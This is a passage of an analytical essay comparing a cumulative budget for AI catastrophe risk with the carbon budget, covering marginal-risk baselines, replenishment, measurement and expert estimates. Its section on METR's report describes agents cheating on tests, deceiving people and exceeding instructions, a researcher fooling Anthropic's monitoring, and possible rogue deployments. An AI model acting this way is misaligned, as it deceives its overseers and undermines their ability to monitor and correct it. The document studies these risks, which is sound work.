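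### Risk against a moving baseline

However the risks combine, someone has to track the total, and the way AI companies now assess risk makes that harder. Mature safety-critical industries usually estimate how likely and how severe the harm from a system would be, and compare the result with a fixed standard. Many AI developers instead assess marginal risk, the difference their model makes relative to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found several baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that if the baseline keeps shifting, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Companies that use different baselines, or measure themselves against each other, may make the problem worse while feeling safer than they are.

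Suppose ten models come out in turn, each adding half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The tenth adds half a point compared with the models already available, but the ten together have added 5 points compared with a world without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates these two baselines and notes that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which one they use. As *marginal risk is bs* observes, a company can also make its marginal risk look as small as it likes by advancing at the same speed in smaller steps.

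A moving baseline would do little harm in this example if somebody kept a running total, because ten increments of half a point still add up to five points. A carbon ledger keeps such a total by adding each tonne to all the earlier ones. But no company is responsible for adding up the other companies' increments.

Even a running sum fails to capture the total risk when companies work side by side and each treats the others as its baseline. The essay argued that because there are only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be at least a third to a tenth of the total. It considered that reduction too small to make a risk of extinction acceptable. A commenter showed that the marginal risk can be much smaller. Suppose three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and each that succeeds has only a 10 percent chance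 of having made it safe. The first to succeed decides the outcome. At least one succeeds with a probability of 99.2 percent, so the chance that everyone dies is 0.9 × 99.2, or about 89 percent. With only two developers it would be about 86 percent, so the third adds only about 3 percentage points.

Each of the three developers can therefore correctly say that its own presence adds less than 3 percentage points. Together, those additions account for less than 9 of the 89 points. The essayist accepted the correction, but it strengthens the case against judging developers by marginal risk, because each developer looks safest by that measure when the total risk is highest.

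Company policies already allow for this reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company might, for example, weaken its own safeguards after a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allowed this only if, among other conditions, the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards remained stronger than the rival's.

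The argument that a second dangerous model adds little risk has some force for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from another. But this holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, where no attacker has to choose between models. If one model carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, a second with the same risk could roughly double the total. A company that dismissed its own 1 percent because a rival had already created the same risk would be ignoring half of that total.

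Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk so that different companies' figures can be compared and show how risk accumulates across the industry. They class this as a shortcoming in how people apply risk management, not as a lack of scientific consensus, and they deliberately offer no solution. They also found that companies' frameworks rarely explain how to combine a single model's different risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and discrimination, into one judgement. This is hard partly because the harms are so unlike each other. A budget for extinction or permanent loss of control avoids most of that difficulty, because every entry refers to the same kind of outcome, but it still needs a rule for adding entries from different companies.

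An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current version (2026) drops that commitment, on the grounds that the overall danger depends on many developers and that a careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry-wide risk is high, it must also publish an analysis comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors.

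These disclosures would help people estimate the total risk, but they don't limit it. The policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may well be unable to prevent what its rivals do. But if every company reasons this way, each treats the others' risk as unavoidable, even though together they could avoid all of it. Under a cumulative budget, each company's own hazard would have to count in full, regardless of the hazard its rivals create.

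## If nothing has gone wrong, has any of the budget been spent?

Carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 still warms the planet, so it still counts against the carbon budget. But a risk taken in 1990 may have no lasting effect if it caused no harm. If AI developers release three dangerous models and none causes harm, it isn't obvious why the world should treat part of its AI risk budget as spent.

### The case for a refund

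The reader who raised the Russian roulette objection to tradeable permits also complained that "the budget replenishes", giving the example of a Friday drive to the cinema. On Thursday, the trip looks like an extra one-in-ten-million chance of dying. By Saturday, the driver is home unharmed and has a whole future to risk again. The proposal's author replied that nothing replenishes, because the charge is for the share of possible futures that an action ruins, weighted by their probability, and coming home safely doesn't change that share.

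Suppose that the budget is 5 percent and that each new AI model carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe at release. In 10,000 equally likely futures, the first three releases cause a catastrophe in 297. The author counts those 297 against the budget, which uses up 2.97 of the 5 percentage points. The reader objects that nothing has gone wrong in the other 9,703 futures, where the next release is exactly as dangerous as the first.

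| Releases so far, all safe | Balance on the ledger | Chance of catastrophe by this point, judged from the start | Chance that the next release causes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 2% | 3.0% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 8 | overdrawn by 3% | 7.7% | 1% |

Someone who approves the first release by looking only at the last column has no reason to refuse the ninth or the ninetieth. Renewing the budget each time it runs out is hardly stricter. After ten budgets of 5 percent each, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, even though nobody approved more than 5 percent at a time.

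### Sticking to the plan

The reader thought that ordinary weighing of benefits against risks gave the right answer, and that a gamble worth taking once may be worth taking many times. Jones's growth model works this way, without keeping a running total of past risk. A planner who reconsidered partway through would choose the same stopping date, and the total risk is a by-product of that choice.

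A fixed cap creates a conflict that Jones's planner never faces. Once five approved releases have used up the budget, the regulator has to refuse a sixth that may be just as safe and useful. The developer will point out, correctly, that the first five did no harm.

Economists disagree about whether such a refusal can be rational. According to a result by Peter Hammond, anyone who keeps to their plans and considers only the consequences still open to them must rank gambles by their probability-weighted value, which rules out a cap on total risk. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina rejected the requirement to consider only the consequences still open. On his view, someone who cares about a gamble as a whole has in a sense consumed the risks they have already run, even if nothing came of them, much as a diner who has finished one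 course chooses the next in light of it. Machina's argument makes it coherent to count past risks against a budget, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do so.

One possible reason is what people who take risks owe to the people who bear them. The philosophy paper *Moral Sunk Costs* is about cases where a worthy goal justifies only so much harm and a failed attempt has already done that much. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Pulling a lever may stop it safely, but may instead send it round a loop, where it kills one person and comes back towards the five. On what the paper calls the Quota View, one death uses up the allowance, and nobody may pull the lever again even if the next pull is 99.9 percent likely to work. On the Prospective View, past deaths don't count, so people could keep pulling the lever without limit. The paper defends a view in between, that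 the reasons for saving the five weaken after each failure but never disappear.

If even actual deaths don't settle whether to continue, a risk that harmed nobody should presumably matter less, which seems to count against an AI ledger. But in one variation, the same person is on the loop every time and suffers intense pain that soon passes and is forgotten. After enough rounds it is plainly wrong to continue, even though nothing remains of the earlier pain. With AI releases, too, the same eight billion people bear the risk each time, mostly without having agreed to it. The comparison is imperfect, because the person on the loop felt the pain, whereas most people never notice a danger that doesn't harm them.

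Another reason for a ledger is that a series of steps can end terribly even when each one looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that delivers an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, and he ends in agony that no amount of money would make worthwhile. In one respect he is more like a carbon emitter than an AI regulator, because his current builds up, while a regulator who has survived a thousand releases may be no worse off than after the first.

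The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh sees the same pattern in decisions about AI. Each slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of extinction and may do a lot of good, so a rule that forbids serious risks will usually permit it. The same rule would probably forbid the whole series of systems, and nothing in the rule determines whether to apply it to each system or to the series. Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that precautionary rules work only if they constrain a person's choices over time, and that people who ignore the risks they have already taken will often break such rules. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take a long-term view, given their record on climate change.

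### What the ledger demands

Engineers who design self-driving vehicles have had to solve a version of this problem. A vehicle might have to keep its chance of a collision below 1 percent over a trip of 100 steps. Planning the whole trip at once is too hard, so the vehicle plans ten steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. Each plan covers a tenth of the trip, but allowing it a tenth of the risk, or 0.1 percent, can break the limit, because a plan can put all of that risk into its first step. The vehicle takes that step, then makes a new plan with a new 0.1 percent. After 100 steps the total could be 10 percent.

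*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen and presents an algorithm that prevents it. The algorithm deducts the risk of each action from a running balance, whether or not the vehicle crashes. It also keeps enough in reserve for an emergency stop, because braking hard in traffic is itself risky. In two simulated driving experiments it was safer and less conservative than strong alternatives, and the team also ran it on a heavy truck. The designers can set a fixed total for a trip, an allowance that grows with time, or both, but they must choose before the vehicle sets off.

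An operator using Banerjee and Raju's method could easily renew the budget without noticing. The method takes one allowed probability that any part of an AI system will exceed its risk limit, and divides it equally among the three parts and all the steps ahead. An allowance of 3.6 percent over twelve months gives each part 0.1 percent a month, minus a margin for estimation error. The guarantee covers the next twelve months. An operator who recalculated the allowances every month, starting again from 3.6 percent each time, would repeat the truck planner's mistake.

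A government would need similar rules for an AI ledger to work. It would have to fix the period in advance, record each risk before anyone knew the outcome, and make each new administration inherit the old balance. It would also need to keep part of the budget in reserve in case shutting a project down was itself dangerous. A company with thousands of trucks can check its arithmetic against the number of crashes, but a government couldn't check its arithmetic this way because there is only one humanity to observe.

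### What survival teaches

The replenishment argument is stronger if surviving a release teaches people something about the next one. In the extreme case where five models all fail together or not at all, suppose that all the danger comes from one shared flaw, which the first release would expose. If that release goes well, the other four carry no risk. The budget should then deduct 1 percent for the first release and nothing for the rest. The balance would stay at 4 percent, because the evidence lowers the estimated risk of later releases but doesn't restore the 1 percent used by the first.

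Usually the evidence is much weaker than that. According to the statistical rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. With any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would have been less than 5 percent.

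The shortcut is inaccurate for very small n, but by the exact calculation, three safe releases rule out only a risk above 63 percent per release. Ruling out a risk above 1 percent takes about 300 safe releases. If the risk were 1 percent, the risk from those 300 releases would add up to sixty times the 5 percent budget, and humanity would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. Each new AI model is supposed to be more capable than the last, so a clean record with older models may be weak evidence about the next one.

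Economists who study environmental tipping points have worked out when a period without a catastrophe is informative. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) model an activity that builds up a stock, such as carbon in the air. Once the stock passes some unknown level, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, but nobody notices the change. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the stock has already passed that level, and that the risk is then 10 percent a year. By their formula, ten years without a catastrophe lower that chance to 27 percent, which is useful evidence but far from proof of safety.

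The timing of the build-up also matters. *Acting in the Darkness* (2026), by the same economists, compares two histories that end with the same stock. Survival is good evidence that the stock has not yet reached the tipping point if it rose long ago and then stayed level, but almost no evidence if it rose sharply in recent years. AI looks more like the second history, because the most capable models are always the newest. Salanié and Liski (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, add a random delay between crossing the threshold and the disaster. In their model, the best policy alternates bursts of experiment with cautious waiting to see what happens.

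Guillouet and Martimort also model officials who ignore the record so far and each take office with the same fixed beliefs. Such officials can be too ready to assume that the tipping point has already passed, so restraint seems pointless and they act too boldly. The model then supports a cap on early activity, at least when the highest possible tipping point is either very near or very far away. If officials are too confident that the danger lies ahead, it may support a minimum level of activity instead. The model therefore supports binding rules in some circumstances, but danger already survived does not itself count against the planner, because the past matters only through the stock it left and the evidence it provided.

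Extinction raises a further problem, because only survivors can examine the record. Suppose that each release carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Humanity would survive 30 releases in about 12 of 10,000 possible futures. Survivors in those 12 who applied the rule of three would conclude that the risk was no more than 10 percent, half its true value.

Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines the evidence. Some think survivors should learn nothing from a clean record, since they would see one however high the risk was. Others think survival is still evidence of low risk, because it is more likely when the risk is low. John Leslie's firing squad example supports the second view. If every marksman misses, the prisoner should suspect that they meant to, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had hit him. The second view seems right in that survivors should update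 a little, but the rule of three already shows how little. The problem is also smaller for a loss of control that leaves people alive to notice it.

A regulator might still lower an old entry if later tests showed that a model had never been capable of causing a catastrophe. But it should require evidence besides the fact that nothing happened. Otherwise it would end up lowering every entry after the fact, which would restore the budget.

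### A closer match than carbon dioxide

Methane may be a better comparison for risks that don't accumulate, because its warming depends mainly on recent emissions. A cattle herd of constant size keeps its methane warming roughly level, and most of that warming fades once the herd is gone. If the danger from AI comes only from what developers are doing now, it should also end when they stop. That would favour a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard at any moment, over a cap on total risk over time.

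But the warming from a steady herd levels off, while under a steady hazard the chance of having had a catastrophe keeps rising. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, that chance reaches 70 percent after ten years. A risk already survived resembles methane that has broken down, but future risks add up more like carbon dioxide. A ceiling on the hazard would limit the total risk only if the ceiling kept falling, as in Ord's example of a risk that shrinks every century, or if the dangerous period were short.

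### Danger that stays behind

Some AI danger persists after a safe release. Advancing to a more capable model carries a step hazard, which ends once the advance is complete. There is also a state hazard, which adds up for as long as the model exists. If five models remain in use and each carries a hazard of 0.05 percent a month, they would use up a 5 percent budget in under two years, even if nobody released anything new.

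A developer that runs a model on its own computers can end most of this danger by switching the model off, provided that nobody has stolen a copy. It can't do so after publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who downloads them can keep running the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. If a model adds 0.05 percent a month to the cumulative hazard, it adds 0.6 percent in total if its developer withdraws it after a year. An openly released model that stays equally dangerous for ten years adds 6 percent, which is more than the whole budget.

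Open weights are therefore the closest thing in AI to emitted carbon dioxide, because they stay in circulation and nobody can easily remove them. But their danger is much harder to predict. It may fade as defences improve, or grow as users find better tools and combine the old model with new ones. Whoever keeps the ledger would have to decide at release how much of the budget the developer had used, based on a guess about the model's entire future.

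Damage to society can also accumulate, even if every model behind it is eventually switched off. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together do serious and possibly irreversible harm.

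The illustration is a thought experiment, set in 2040, about an AI-driven cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived. By then, AI-made propaganda has destroyed trust, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The attack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

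In a world like this, a year without a catastrophe can still make the next year more dangerous. Suppose the yearly hazard starts at 0.1 percent and accumulated damage raises it by 0.1 percentage points every year. The first ten years add 5.5 percentage points to the cumulative hazard, and the next ten add 15.5. Even a regulator who cared only about the future would have to track the damage already done, though not the risks already survived.

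Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That may be so, but a budget needs a unit, and nobody knows how much unemployment equals a given loss of trust. Societies can also repair some of the damage, and Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries.

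The hypothesis casts more doubt on treating survival so far as evidence of safety. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to the build-up to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks and nothing prompted stricter rules until reserves were too low. The years without a crisis looked like proof of safety while the danger grew. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants similar ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI.

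Climate change also involves chance. Guillouet and Martimort cite a World Bank warning that exceeding 2 °C could trigger abrupt events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or a release of methane from thawing permafrost. Each tonne of carbon dioxide therefore adds a little warming and slightly raises the odds of such an event. If the world passed 2 °C and its ice sheets happened to survive, it would still be 2 °C warmer and would face the same risk again the following year. How far the same is true of AI depends on which models are still in circulation and how much damage they have already done.

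## Can AI risk be measured as emissions are?

Hardly anyone measures carbon dioxide as it leaves a chimney or an exhaust pipe. Statisticians calculate it from the fuel, because the carbon in coal, oil and gas ends up in the air when somebody burns it:

emissions = fuel burned × carbon content × share of the carbon that burns

A tonne of coal might be 70 percent carbon. Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.664 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning all the carbon in that coal produces 0.7 × 3.664, or about 2.6 tonnes.

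The method works well because so few products matter. Based on figures in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), coal, oil and gas accounted for 94 percent of the world's fossil emissions in 2024, a category that also includes cement. Companies already weigh these fuels, sell them and pay tax on them, so most of the records would exist even without concern about the climate. Statisticians calculate what a country burned by adding imports to production, then subtracting exports and whatever went into storage. The world total requires only production figures, because imports and exports cancel out.

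Governments publish national inventories on this basis, but often years late, so researchers make earlier estimates. *CREA EU CO2 Tracker Methodology* (Thieriot, Myllyvirta and Rushwood, 2026) describes a tracker that estimates the European Union's emissions from fuel before the official statistics are complete. The tracker's recent figures rely more on assumptions, and the team may revise them as better data arrive.

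*Global carbon budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) puts fossil emissions in 2024 at 10.3 ± 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 38 GtCO2. The range is one standard deviation, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that it contains the true figure. Land-use change, such as clearing forests, added 1.3 ± 0.7 billion tonnes. That error is over half the estimate, because forest carbon isn't sold by the tonne and researchers have to model it from land-use records. Together they came to 42.4 ± 3.2 GtCO2, an error of about 8 percent.

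### Checking the count against the air

Carbon that people emit has to go somewhere, so scientists can check the total by looking for it. Instruments around the world measure how much carbon dioxide the air gains each year, and models and observations supply estimates of what the oceans and land absorb. Friedlingstein and colleagues give these figures for 2024:

| Carbon in 2024 | Billion tonnes |
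|---|---|
| Emitted from fossil fuels and cement | 10.3 ± 0.5 |
| Emitted from land-use change | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Added to the air | 7.9 ± 0.2 |
| Absorbed by the oceans | 3.4 ± 0.4 |
| Absorbed by the land | 1.9 ± 1.1 |

People emitted 11.6 billion tonnes of carbon, but the last three rows add up to 13.2 billion. The published gap, calculated before rounding, is 1.7 billion tonnes, or about 15 percent of emissions. The team suspects that it overestimated either the growth of carbon in the air or the amount absorbed. The gaps since 1959 nearly cancel out, so the check works well over decades but poorly for a single year.

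Scientists are still adjusting the global check on reported emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *The Global Carbon Budget* (2025) raised the estimated share of emissions that the oceans absorbed over the past decade from 26 to 29 percent and cut the estimate for land from 29 to 21 percent. The check also does not show which country has misreported, because winds mix carbon dioxide from all countries.

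National emissions can be hard to measure reliably, as China's case shows. *Behind the Data* (2023), by the Chinese research organisation iGDP, found that every database it examined based its estimate of China's emissions directly or indirectly on the government's energy statistics. Agreement among the databases is therefore weak evidence that the statistics are right. As of 2023, China had published complete emissions inventories for only five years, most recently 2014.

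In 2015, China raised its official figure for 2012 coal use by about 17 percent. The same year, Zhu Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Chinese coal released about 40 percent less carbon per tonne than the standard international figure. Their estimate of China's emissions was lower than earlier ones, even though they counted more fuel. Both errors were large, but researchers could find them by checking fuel records and testing coal samples.

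Offset markets have a worse record. The buyer of a carbon offset pays someone else to avoid or remove emissions so that the buyer can go on emitting. The number of tonnes saved depends on what would have happened without the payment, which nobody can observe, and both buyer and seller gain from an overestimate. Probst and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of projects that had issued credits for nearly a billion tonnes, and estimated that less than 16 percent of those credits represented real reductions. An entry in an AI risk ledger would resemble an offset more than a coal receipt, because it too would describe something that didn't happen.

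### Asking experts

The formula for emissions multiplies the amount of an activity, such as burning coal, by the carbon released per unit. A similar formula for AI might multiply the number of dangerous incidents by the chance that each turns into a catastrophe. Suppose that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, break out of their restrictions 100 times in a year. If each escape has a one-in-100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk for the year is about 0.1 percent. If the chance is one in 1,000, the risk is about 10 percent. Somebody could count the escapes, but a laboratory can't measure the chance that one ends in catastrophe as it can measure the carbon in coal.

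Most published figures therefore come from asking people. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. Some individuals also publish their own estimates, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

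| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (median) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
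| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Next ten years | About 35% |

These answers differ partly because people were answering different questions. Shlegeris mostly agrees with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. On that view, a 35 percent chance of takeover implies about a 9 percent chance of extinction from a takeover. Some summit attendees said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it, but others may have counted such a future.

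The periods these estimates cover matter just as much. A 25 percent chance before 2100 corresponds to a steady hazard of about 0.4 percent a year, while 35 percent over ten years corresponds to 4.3 percent, eleven times as much. Assuming a steady hazard is a simplification, since few of these experts expect the danger to be the same in 2027 as in 2090.

Even people who answer the same question disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, leaving out the few who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. The ordinary average of those two endpoints is about 18 percent, while their geometric average, which forecasters often prefer for very small probabilities, is 0.06 percent. If the budget were 5 percent, the risk would be more than three times the limit by the first average and far below it by the second.

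Averaging thermometer readings works because the errors scatter around the true temperature and the thermometers can be calibrated. Experts on AI risk read each other's work, so their errors probably run in the same direction, and there are no past extinctions against which to calibrate their estimates. The average also depends on who is asked. Readers of the 2026 survey pointed out that people who think the danger is small are less likely to work on it or attend a summit about it.

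The wording of a question can also produce inconsistent answers. When AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, the median answer was 5 percent. Other researchers in the same survey gave a median of 10 percent for the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI, even though the general outcome includes this one and must be at least as likely.

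A ledger would have to record the hazard that each developer created this year, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. Even a perfect survey of this kind would not provide that figure, because respondents forecast how the century will turn out, including the effect of any laws that governments might pass.

### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers break the risk into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, does this for a catastrophe by 2070. It gives a 65 percent chance that people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI by then, an 80 percent chance that they will have strong incentives to do so, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. If all three hold, it puts the chance that such systems seek power in harmful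 ways at 65 percent, the chance that this disempowers nearly all of humanity at 40 percent, and the chance that the result is an existential catastrophe at 95 percent. The product is about 5 percent.

With this approach, critics can see which step to attack, but the result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each of the first five numbers by a fifth gives nearly 13 percent. Carlsmith's own estimate rose to over 10 percent within about a year, without any catastrophe or near miss to prompt it. Revising an estimate like that is good forecasting practice, but under a risk budget of 5 percent, the revision would decide whether AI development could continue.

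### An outside look at four companies

Tests of real systems give firmer evidence. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the research group METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The companies also gave METR private information, such as how they used AI agents in their own work. METR assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

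METR tested agents' ability with six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In some runs that appeared successful, the agent had cheated, which makes test scores hard to interpret. Unlike coal, whose carbon content stays the same when it is measured, an AI agent can behave differently when it is tested.

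To judge motive, METR collected incidents and rated them on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task, or to appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The models of early 2026 did their hardest thinking in readable text, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to disable or fool the monitors.

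The report concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

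This is much better evidence than a survey because outsiders with access to the companies gathered it from real models. But its conclusion contains no probability. To enter it in a ledger, somebody would have to estimate how often agents start rogue deployments, how often these grow before anyone notices, and how often a large one ends in permanent loss of control. A finding about rogue agents also doesn't cover terrorists who use AI to make weapons. METR did show that an outside group can periodically assess a whole company, an approach it considers more promising than assessing each model on release. A ledger would need that kind of regular inspection, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them to the public.

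### Harms nobody has listed

An assessment can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more dangers. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely on observed catastrophes tend to assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen.

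Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. The Treasury sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, and asked them to estimate their losses. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, although no such attack had ever happened. Under the proposal, an agency would write equally detailed AI scenarios and send them to experienced insurance underwriters, who would estimate how often each might occur and how much damage it would do. The agency would publish the results, then repeat the process with a new scenario.

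The expected yearly loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of frequency times damage. If an analyst has only a probability π of thinking of a scenario with frequency λ and average damage ξ, the analyst will on average underestimate the loss by (1 − π)λξ. In an AI risk budget, every scenario ends in the same catastrophe, so the analyst can leave out damage and add the frequencies to get a yearly hazard. Suppose the underwriters put three routes to catastrophe at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 percent a year, for a total of 0.4 percent. If the scenario writers then think of a fourth route at 0.2 percent, the estimated hazard rises by half, to 0.6 percent, although the world has not become more dangerous.

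Separating the writers from the underwriters should stop a vivid story from leading to a high probability estimate. A writer's job is to imagine the worst, but an underwriter can still judge that it will almost never happen. This protection fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a single inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban something harmless.

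They also acknowledge a bigger weakness: estimates of an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against real events. Underwriters who misjudge hurricanes lose money and learn from it, but they could not learn about extinction this way. Scenarios can also overlap, so adding them can count the same danger twice. A misaligned AI might deliberately choose a method that nobody had written down, so the team suggests keeping some scenarios secret, which would be hard to reconcile with a public ledger. The exercise is probably more useful for finding out what to test and guard against than for producing a total, because the total leaves out every danger that nobody has imagined.

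### A known limit and an unknown balance

Scientists know fairly well how much carbon people have emitted, but they are less sure how much more people can emit. With an AI risk budget, governments could set an exact limit, such as 5 percent, in a treaty, but they would have little idea how much of it developers had already used.

This matters most when an estimate changes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 carbon accounts raised the estimate of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 GtCO2 a year, largely because cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. Over ten years, the revision totals about 3 GtCO2, or less than a month of current emissions.

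A revision to AI risk could be far larger. A budget of 5 percent allows a cumulative hazard of 0.0513. Suppose assessors estimate the industry's hazard at 0.05 percent a month for four years, which adds up to 0.024, less than half of the budget. A new test then shows that the safeguards never worked as well as believed, and the assessors raise their estimate to 0.15 percent a month for the whole period. The cumulative hazard becomes 0.072, which means developers went over the limit after 34 months, more than a year before the test.

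The regulator would have to either leave the old entries alone, which rewards developers for getting a low estimate accepted early, or correct them, which may leave a developer that followed every instruction with no budget. Correcting them would make the total more accurate, but investors and engineers couldn't plan around a balance that might suddenly disappear. A large reserve would reduce this problem, but the regulator would then have to forbid some projects that later turn out to have been safe.

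### Are upper bounds enough?

The proposal for tradeable permits to endanger the world addresses these difficulties by requiring only a verified upper bound on the risk, rather than its true value. If engineers can show that a safeguard keeps some failure below a certain probability, the developer can deduct that probability, and the budget determines how many safeguards the developer needs. The proposal cites rocket designers, who calculate how likely components are to fail and duplicate the critical ones.

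Duplication works if the copies fail independently. If three computers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and fail independently, all three will fail together on one flight in a billion. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch because its main and backup navigation units ran the same software and failed for the same reason. Multiplying their separate failure rates would not have given the chance of losing both.

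A critic of the permits proposal made this objection more generally, arguing that the largest danger nearly always lies outside the model. The critic cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, which lost most of its money in 1998 in market conditions that its models had treated as almost impossible. The critic added that people who trust such a model often take more of the risks it leaves out.

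Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this worry into arithmetic in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which took the safety of particle colliders as its main example. An upper bound holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the total risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Suppose a developer proves that a model has at most a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5 percent chance that the proof rests on a mistake, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is 10 percent, the total risk is about 0.51 percent, or about fifty times the bound. Tightening the bound to one in a billion would lower the total only to 0.50 percent, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, which the proof does not measure.

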